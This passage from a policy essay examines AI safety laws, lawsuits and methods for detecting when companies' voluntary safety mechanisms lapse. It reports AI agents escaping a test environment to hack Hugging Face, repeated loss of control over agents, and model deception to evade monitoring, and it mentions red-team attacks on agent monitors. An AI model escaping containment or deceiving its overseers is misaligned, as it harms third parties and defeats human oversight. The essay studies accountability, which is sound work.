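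The legal duty to maintain an internal channel has two weaknesses. First, it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Second, the fines don't clearly cover the channel. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow one's own framework. A company that ignored its internal channel would face these fines only if it had also promised the channel in its framework, though the employee could still go to court.

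In California, bug bounties are still voluntary, and so is red-teaming unless a company commits to it in its framework. The promises companies made earlier to the White House on both therefore still matter.

### The incident that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, though it seems like the kind of event an AI incident law should cover.

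The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that steals data but hurts nobody does not meet the definition.

A reporting duty can stay fully in force while very little gets reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count as a critical incident, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

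California has started to respond. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

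The law also has a modest safeguard against becoming outdated. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Without updates, a fixed computing threshold could end up covering the wrong companies.

### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing (red-teaming), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California leaves red-teaming to each company's framework.

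The Act contains little detail on how to do this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance some other way.

The code's yearly framework assessment is the closest thing in any of these laws to a test for decay. A signatory must check whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, and must list any cases where it hasn't, with the reasons. When it updates the framework, it must record what changed and why. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release and keep that report current.

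Much of this information goes to the regulator rather than the public. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks only as far as necessary to deal with the risks. Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026, but it could in principle have given one to the AI Office in confidence. European law may therefore keep some mechanisms working even though outside trackers would score them as missing.

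New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, partly because the state amended it to match, but it gives companies less time to report an incident and sets higher fines for repeat offenders. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

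| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and code | New York, RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2027 | Signed September 2026 |
| Framework review | Every year | Every year | Every year | No set interval |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours | No duty to report to the public |
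| Who checks | Attorney general; emergency office receives reports | EU AI Office | Attorney general and a new state office | The company's own team, auditor and board |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, while California relies much more on companies' own accounts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen verification and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

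### How much a fine changes

A $1 million fine is small for these companies, but a law can still change whether upkeep pays. Take the earlier example of a red-team programme that costs $2 million a year, where exposure for dropping it would cost the company $50 million and the chance of exposure has fallen to 2%. Suppose the company promised the programme in its framework, so dropping it also risks the maximum California fine for one violation:

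2% × ($50 million + $1 million) = $1.02 million

The company still saves money by letting the programme lapse. But a law also leads to paperwork, whistleblowers and subpoenas, which make exposure more likely. If they raised the chance of exposure to 5%, the expected loss would be $2.55 million (5% of $51 million), and the company would keep the programme. In this example, nearly all the law's benefit comes from better detection.

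The European fine is big enough to matter by itself. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. Even with a 2% chance of exposure, the expected loss at that maximum would be $12 million. Actual fines would probably be well below the maximum, and a regulator would first have to prove a breach.

The total fine in California could also grow if each release without the promised tests counted as a separate violation. But because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of six weeks of red-teaming by outside biologists.

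### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards in its own framework. This was the first prominent allegation that a company had violated SB 53. Before the law, the complaint would have concerned only a voluntary policy.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the watchdog had misread the framework, and that the company had tried to clarify the ambiguous wording in the safety report released with the model.

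SB 53 doesn't make clear whether a defence like this explains the framework or narrows it. If OpenAI was only explaining what the framework had always meant, it had nothing new to justify, but if it was narrowing the framework, it arguably made a material modification and owed the public a revised version with reasons. SB 53 has an exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but none for failing to follow the framework. Still, a court would first have to decide what an ambiguous framework required.

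Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so an outside group that finds a lapse, such as the Midas Project, has to persuade the attorney general to act on it.

### The lawsuits that followed the hack

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His office had opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition law can reach breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a role in the case.

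The allegations describe a mechanism that existed on paper but didn't work. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight. Yet hundreds of agents took part in an attack for about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. Scoring OpenAI's published statements about monitoring would not have revealed any of these alleged failures.

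These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray it. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also cited stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices in question.

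California has subpoena power, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI had answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, researchers who rely on voluntary disclosure are unlikely to learn more.

Eight other states (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) had already filed separate consumer-protection cases on 14 October. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported claims that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence, while OpenAI presents it as safe. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the October litigation also covered the hacking. OpenAI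 replied that it had built age-specific protections that many rivals lack, and that no system could be perfect.

Consumer-protection cases can cost a company far more than penalties under SB 53. Newsroom America noted that the same approach had won $942 million from Meta, and Levy (2026) reported an $18 billion Meta settlement over children's safety in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. These laws also apply to voluntary promises, since a company that advertises a safeguard it no longer runs may be deceiving its customers. They offer little help if the company stops mentioning the safeguard, which is the way many climate targets disappeared.

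The timing of these cases suggests that legal enforcement may itself depend on public attention. Bonta's suit followed a hack that made headlines around the world, whereas the February complaint concerned the meaning of one sentence in a policy. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the hack was clearly more serious. But attorneys general have limited staff, and most of them have to win elections. If they mainly pursue well-known failures, a company could illegally neglect an inbox for years before anyone acted.

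### An accord with deadlines

On 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force and the six signatories of the White House accord, including SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called "nonbinding". Each company must form its internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan added that the companies had also set January dates for board reviews.

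Deadlines make the accord much easier to check. In January, a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadlines.

The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have to assess controls without an agreed standard. This could be harmless if they spend January learning how each company works. The December deadline can show only whether auditors were hired, and the bigger test is whether the audits continue every year.

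### What happened under older laws

A reporting duty can fail badly without enforcement, as it has in medical research. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, usually within a year of the trial's main completion date. Sponsors who don't can face fines of more than $10,000 a day.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of the trials, and for 41% on time. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. The Food and Drug Administration can fine sponsors that don't report, but it issued its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law requiring them to report.

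Compliance was poor from the beginning, so this isn't quite evidence of decay. But it does show that lapses can remain widespread for years despite a legal duty, a public register and a large theoretical fine. More encouragingly for AI, companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, probably because they had staff whose job was to file the results. The leading AI developers can afford such staff.

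The best evidence that oversight helps companies keep voluntary promises comes from air pollution regulation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to look for their own violations and disclose them to the regulator. These facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors.

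But Short and Toffel also found that facilities were less likely to keep their promise if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. They concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Regulators choose which facilities to inspect, so the study isn't an experiment, but its results fit the calculation above, in which the chance of detection mattered much more than a small fine.

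For AI, this favours the European approach of regular reports to an office that can test models. California does not routinely inspect companies' red teams. The accord's auditors could come closest to regular surveillance in the United States, but the companies choose them, and Short and Toffel's finding is about regulators.

Jiang and colleagues found that emissions targets for 2020 disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. This is the opposite of what we would expect if disclosure laws reliably kept promises visible.

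The comparison doesn't show that the laws caused the disappearances. Jiang and colleagues tracked targets through the voluntary CDP survey, and a company that has to file an official report may put less effort into it. Countries with disclosure laws also differ from others in their industries and in how often their governments revise climate goals, and those revisions can lead companies to replace their targets. And a law can require a company to publish this year's emissions without requiring it to say what became of a target it announced five years ago.

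That last gap exists in AI law too. SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, but the rule doesn't cover promises made in a blog post or at a summit unless the company copies them into the framework. SB 53 would not require OpenAI to explain dropping its 20% compute pledge, for example.

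## How can decay be detected early?

Outsiders can cheaply spot a change to a published policy within a day. An unanswered safety inbox is much harder to notice, because the web page looks the same whether or not anyone replies. Someone has to test the mechanism or check it from inside the company.

### Comparing copies of policy pages

Software can do most of the work of watching a company's published policies:

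1. A program downloads each policy page on a schedule and saves a dated copy.
2. It strips out the menus, banners and other layout, leaving only the text.
3. It compares the text with the previous copy and marks every word the company added or removed.
4. A person reads the marked passages, judges whether the substance changed and checks whether the company announced it.

Open Terms Archive, which records the policies of online services, has a collection for generative AI. Since November 2025 it has copied 56 documents from 12 services twice a day. The Midas Project covers safety policies specifically. Gallagher says its dashboard, Watchtower, tracks both changes to these policies and violations of them.

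Comparison software detects a change in a footnote as easily as one in a headline. It would have marked Anthropic's competitor clause in October 2024, which the company left out of its changelog. But Anthropic changed a lot of other text in that version, so a person would still have had to read the marked passages closely.

Most alerts won't matter. Copying 56 documents twice a day means 56 × 2 × 365 = 40,880 comparisons a year. Suppose ten of them contain a change that weakens a promise, and the software catches nine. Suppose it also raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the rest, because of a redesign, a corrected typo or a new date:

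40,870 × 0.5% ≈ 204 false alarms

The reviewer would get about 213 alerts, of which nine matter, or one in 24. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 36 hours a year. One person can manage that, but may stop reading carefully after twenty false alarms in a row. If better filtering cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, there would be about 50 alerts, and nearly one in five would matter. These rates are invented, but anyone looking for rare events faces this problem.

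Automatic severity ratings are not yet a reliable way to detect decay early. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial service that monitors 59 AI platforms, recently rated four alerts. It gave its only "high" rating to an alert that began with a name change to SpaceXSI in xAI's terms of service. An alert that began with a new date on the privacy policy of Cursor, a coding tool, got "medium". So did an alert about Anthropic restructuring its usage policy, which a reader who opened only the "high" alert would have missed.

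The copies also have gaps. Open Terms Archive's AI collection began after most of the silent changes researchers have found in safety policies, so it can't help date them. Captures also fail, for example when a company moves a page or blocks automated visitors, and the project asks volunteers to help restore them. The Internet Archive can fill some gaps, but it doesn't copy every page on a regular schedule. If its two nearest copies are six months apart, a researcher can date a change only to within those six months, and will miss any edit the company reversed in between. Before accusing a company of deleting a page, the researcher should open the address by hand, because a failed capture can look like a deletion.

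A program that watches a fixed list of pages will also miss new documents. Gallagher reports that just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. He describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers. Comparing the two latest versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy would not have revealed this. Someone therefore needs to search the company's site for new policies, perhaps once a month, and read them. xAI's first draft framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and a program that checked only whether the document existed would not have detected them.

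Some lapses leave nothing to compare, so outsiders find them only by asking questions, as the Midas Project did about Google's Deep Think update, or by reading closely. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its GPT-5.3-Codex safety report that it was activating safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet its own standard. Only someone who read the whole report alongside the framework would have noticed.

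### Expiry dates

An expiry date on a contact page can expose neglect, because someone has to keep renewing it.

The best-known example is security.txt, a text file that a company puts at a standard address on its website to tell people where to report security flaws. The file must include an expiry date. IANA's *security.txt Fields*, the official registry for the format, defines this date as the time "after which this file is considered stale". The standard recommends a date less than a year ahead.

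Many organisations ignore the requirement. URIports' *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes* found the file on 6,816 of the million most popular domains:

| Expiry date | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Missing | 46% |
| Invalid | 4% |
| Already passed | 18% |
| Within a week | 0.3% |
| Too far in the future | 23% |

URIports found that about half the security.txt files it checked had a usable expiry date, and that more than a third of those dates had passed. URIports sells monitoring services, so it has an interest in finding mistakes, but anyone can repeat the measurement because the files are public. Its own repeat, *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025), found that more sites had the file but that compliance was still a significant problem. Poteat and Li (2021), in *Who You Gonna Call?*, had already monitored these files and their faults for 15 months, so tracking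 a set of contact pages over time is quite practical.

An expired file shows that nobody has updated it, but the address in it may still work, and an employee may only have forgotten to renew the file. It is worse when an unexpired file lists an address that nobody checks. This can happen if a company sets the expiry date ten years ahead or writes a script that renews it every month. The date is therefore a good test only if a person has to confirm that the contact works before renewing it.

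A shorter renewal period gives an earlier warning. If a company abandons a contact at a random point in a one-year period, outsiders will wait six months on average for the expiry date to pass. With a three-month period, they would wait about six weeks. Each renewal takes the company a few minutes, and an outsider can check the dates at hundreds of companies with a short program.

AI companies could put the same kind of date on pages for reporting jailbreaks or other safety problems, which security.txt wasn't designed for. Others have already copied the idea. *DNS Security TXT, Five Years On* describes a method for publishing security contacts in the internet's address system that now also requires a field showing how fresh the information is. Its proposers had found only 181 domains using the method.

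### Regular signs of life

A company can also regularly publish something that it couldn't easily produce if the mechanism had stopped. For a bug bounty, this could be the number of reports received, the number paid and the median time to reply, every quarter. Anthropic's safety framework already requires a risk report every three to six months. METR's *Updates*, the evaluator's dated list of its publications, includes reviews of Anthropic risk reports from February and August 2026, six months apart.

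Warrant canaries show how early detection can go wrong. US authorities can demand a user's data from a company and forbid it to disclose the demand. Some companies therefore regularly published a statement that they had never received such a demand. If the statement stopped appearing, readers were supposed to infer that the company had received one.

In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit stated that it had never received a secret demand for user data. It left that statement out of the next report. The chief executive, Steve Huffman, wouldn't explain why, saying he had been advised not to comment either way. Many readers concluded that Reddit had received such a demand. They may have been right, but a cautious lawyer could have removed the statement for another reason.

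In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and several partners launched Canary Watch, a website that tracked these statements until 2016. The project saw canaries vanish and return, miss their updates, or disappear because the websites hosting them had gone. The statements had no common format, which made them hard to check automatically, and nobody could tell which absences were meaningful.

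Usually no gag order stops an AI company from saying whether its bug bounty still runs, so anyone tracking the program can ask. Deciding in advance how many missed updates count as a warning also helps.

Suppose 2% of programmes have lapsed. A lapsed programme misses its quarterly update 80% of the time, and a working one misses it 5% of the time because somebody was busy. After one missed update, the chance that the programme has lapsed is:

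(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

After one missed update, the programme is probably still fine. After two in a row, the chance that it has decayed rises to about 84%, if the misses are independent. They may not be, since the same overworked employee might well miss both, and the inputs are guesses. Still, it seems sensible to ask after the first miss and raise the alarm after the second.

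### Sending test reports

Submitting reports is the most direct way to learn whether a company answers them. A tester finds a real flaw, reports it through the public form, and records when the company acknowledges the report, gives a verdict and fixes the flaw.

A handful of reports can reveal a serious problem. If a company ignores one report in five, the chance that it will answer all ten of a tester's reports is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The tester therefore has an 89% chance of catching at least one failure. The chances for other numbers are:

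| Share of reports ignored | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

This assumes that the company ignores reports at random. If it answers every report about stolen passwords and none about jailbreaks, ten test reports about passwords will not reveal the problem. The tests should therefore cover each kind of flaw the company claims to accept.

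Ten tests are much less useful for showing that a channel has got worse. Suppose a tracker raises the alarm when four or more of its ten reports go unanswered. If the company's true rate of ignored reports has stayed at 20%, the chance of a false alarm is 12%. If the rate has doubled to 40%, the chance of an alarm is only 62%. Reply times carry more information than a count of ignored reports, because a reply that takes 40 days is a warning sign that the count would record as a success.

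A tester who spreads ten reports over the year sends one about every five weeks. If the reporting channel stops working completely and the tester allows 30 days for a reply, the tester will detect the first failure within about ten weeks. Early detection is much harder when a company gives itself 90 days to respond, so the tester should time the first human reply separately from the final verdict.

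The reports should describe real flaws. Fake ones would waste the time of people already struggling with AI-written junk reports, as curl's maintainers were, and could delay a response to something dangerous. Even real reports take staff time. If each needs two hours, ten a year would take 20 hours, which is trivial for OpenAI but considerable for a start-up with one security engineer. If ten watchdogs each sent that many, the start-up would spend 200 hours a year on them, so watchdogs should share results.

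Testing a company without its permission may break the rules of its bounty, but the staff who read the inbox will behave differently if they know a test is coming. A reasonable compromise is for a senior manager to agree to some tests during the year without telling those staff when to expect them. Companies that expect to fail will probably refuse, so the results will make the industry look better than it is.

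Special treatment is harder to prevent. Staff will answer a well-known watchdog quickly, even if an unknown student waits for months. A tracker can measure this by having ordinary researchers send half the reports under their own names, then comparing reply times.

If the company does not consent, the tracker can still collect dates from people who have reported flaws, at no cost to the company. But people with complaints are more likely to take part, so researchers should sign up before they send their reports and log every report, including those that went well.

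### Repeating tests on the model

Some safety mechanisms work inside the product, where outsiders can test them directly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models about more than 400 social issues at intervals and records what they refuse to answer. The researchers applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation tool and DeepSeek, and found evidence that it can detect unannounced changes in company policy.

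A tracker could do something similar with the filters that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. Suppose a model blocks 190 of 200 test prompts in January and 170 in June. A drop from 95% to 85% on that many prompts is too large to attribute to chance. But the company may have loosened the filter on purpose because it was blocking harmless chemistry homework, so the result is a reason to ask the company what changed. Testers also need the company's permission to test dangerous subjects, or they could lose their accounts. They have to keep the prompts private so that nobody trains a model to pass the test.

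### Inside access

An outsider can't see how long an internal whistleblowing investigation takes or how many days the red team had with a model, so someone has to check from inside the company.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, unusually deep access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) called "employee-like". The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got desks, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

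METR had already begun work in August, and its first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related gap between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might exceed two overall. The statements don't contradict each other, but they leave different impressions, which only someone with both versions could point out.

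The public got much less of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa noted that Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and quoted METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

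A company may redact less than the terms of a review allow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or block it completely, but Anthropic removed nothing. That review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer commercial secrets than a review based on deeper access would. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but the company also has more reason to redact it.

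In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A verdict on such questions isn't worth much without evidence. But decay is often simpler to check. An evaluator could confirm in a sentence whether anyone read last month's flaw reports, or how long outside biologists had with the latest model, and publishing these facts would hardly help a competitor.

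This METR assessment concerned how far AI is speeding up research, not whether safety mechanisms had decayed. Two of its other projects come closer to testing for decay. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one of its employees carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. If the evaluators went back every year and first retried the old attacks, they would learn whether each company had kept up its repairs. The repeat visits would need to follow the same procedure, because inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has warned, according to EconoTimes.

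Such visits are expensive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the effort for one at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Two visits a year at five companies would take 275 person-weeks, or around six full-time specialists. METR can probably afford that, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Confidential access also makes the evaluator a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

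METR's independence has also been questioned. It takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has itself acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement whenever it likes, so this is another voluntary safety mechanism that could decay like the others. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

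Inside access also can't make up for a weak commitment. Gallagher points out that an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably conclude that it had, because the framework requires so little.

### What companies can do themselves

Companies could make most of this detective work unnecessary. Tatlow ends the review of quiet changes to climate targets with five proposals from the Net Zero Tracker, which would suit AI companies just as well:

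- a one-page summary at the top of each report, including any material changes since the last one
- a plain explanation of what changed and why
- the same terms for revisions every year
- old versions that stay online
- as much visibility for a change as for the original announcement

Anthropic already does much of this for its safety framework, though it gave little publicity to dropping its ASL-4 promise. Equal visibility is the most demanding of the five proposals because it requires a company to publicise that it has weakened or dropped a commitment. If OpenAI had followed it, the company would have announced the broader wording of its 20% compute pledge and shown the old wording next to it.

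Naming the person responsible for each safety mechanism would also help, although this isn't among the tracker's proposals. Brinsa identifies co-founder Sam McCandlish as the responsible scaling officer for Anthropic's framework, but few companies name the person who runs a safety inbox or an outside testing programme. If they did, outsiders would know when that person left and could ask who had taken over. Some staff may not want their names on a public page. For them, a job title and the date of the last review would work nearly as well.

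All this takes a company a few hours for each revision. The bigger drawback is bad publicity, so the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to do it voluntarily. Outsiders should still compare the texts themselves, because a company decides what its changelog includes.

### Letting AI agents search

AI agents can reduce the work of finding documents. Wan and colleagues used agents to search for information about companies' practices for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and found that the agents meaningfully improved the search. The team still reviewed every item by hand, and the index took a year.

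Agents have become much more capable since then, and a tracker could now reasonably use one to search a company's site every week for new policies, or to look for contradictions like the one on page 29 of OpenAI's safety report. But checking an agent's findings reveals which are false, not what the agent missed, and a missed document is the more serious error when a tracker is about to report that a company has published nothing.

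To test the agent, the tracker can choose ten documents it already knows about, leave them out of the instructions and count how many the agent finds. If the agent finds only seven, a failed search is weak evidence that a document doesn't exist. The tracker should also ask the company before publishing a claim that a document is missing. Using agents from two developers would make the result less likely to depend on what one system tends to miss or on its developer's interests.

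### A minimal plan for one company

One part-time researcher could monitor the main safety mechanisms at a single company. The hours below are rough guesses:

| What to check | How often | When to act | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About ten policy pages, plus a search for new ones | Software compares daily; a person reads the alerts weekly | The company changes a duty, number, deadline or scope without announcing it | 15 |
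| Model cards | At each release | No card on release day, or two major releases in a row with no sign of outside testing | 24 |
| Reporting contacts | Monthly | A page is missing, an expiry date has passed or an email bounces | 2 |
| Replies to reports | Ten real reports a year, with consent | Ask after one unanswered report; suspect decay after four | 40 |
| Risk reports, bounty totals and other regular updates | On each due date | Ask after one missed update; suspect decay after two | 4 |
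| People in charge | Quarterly | Someone leaves and the company names no successor within 60 days | 5 |
| Annual write-up | Once a year | Publish it even if nothing has changed | 30 |

That comes to 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work. The first round takes longer because somebody has to list the company's promises, save the earliest available copies and record a baseline of how each mechanism works now.

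When a change crosses a threshold, the researcher should write to the company, allow two weeks for an answer, and then publish the finding with any reply. Urgent safety problems need a faster route. The entry should say whether the change was open, silent or still unexplained, and the researcher should correct it if the company later produces evidence that it is wrong.

The plan also has to continue after the person running it stops, which AI Lab Watch did not. Whoever runs the tracker should agree in writing with a second organisation, such as a university library, that it will take over if updates stop for three months. Both should hold the passwords and a full copy of the data. Open Terms Archive already has a second organisation using its records, the Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen, which collects policies for long-term research.

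If funding is about to run out, the tracker's team should stop the daily copies last. They cost almost nothing and nobody can make them later, whereas a new team can resume the interviews and test reports after a gap. At the start, the team should set aside enough money to pay for a year of copying and the handover. It should also put an expiry date on the tracker's front page so readers will know if nobody is maintaining it.
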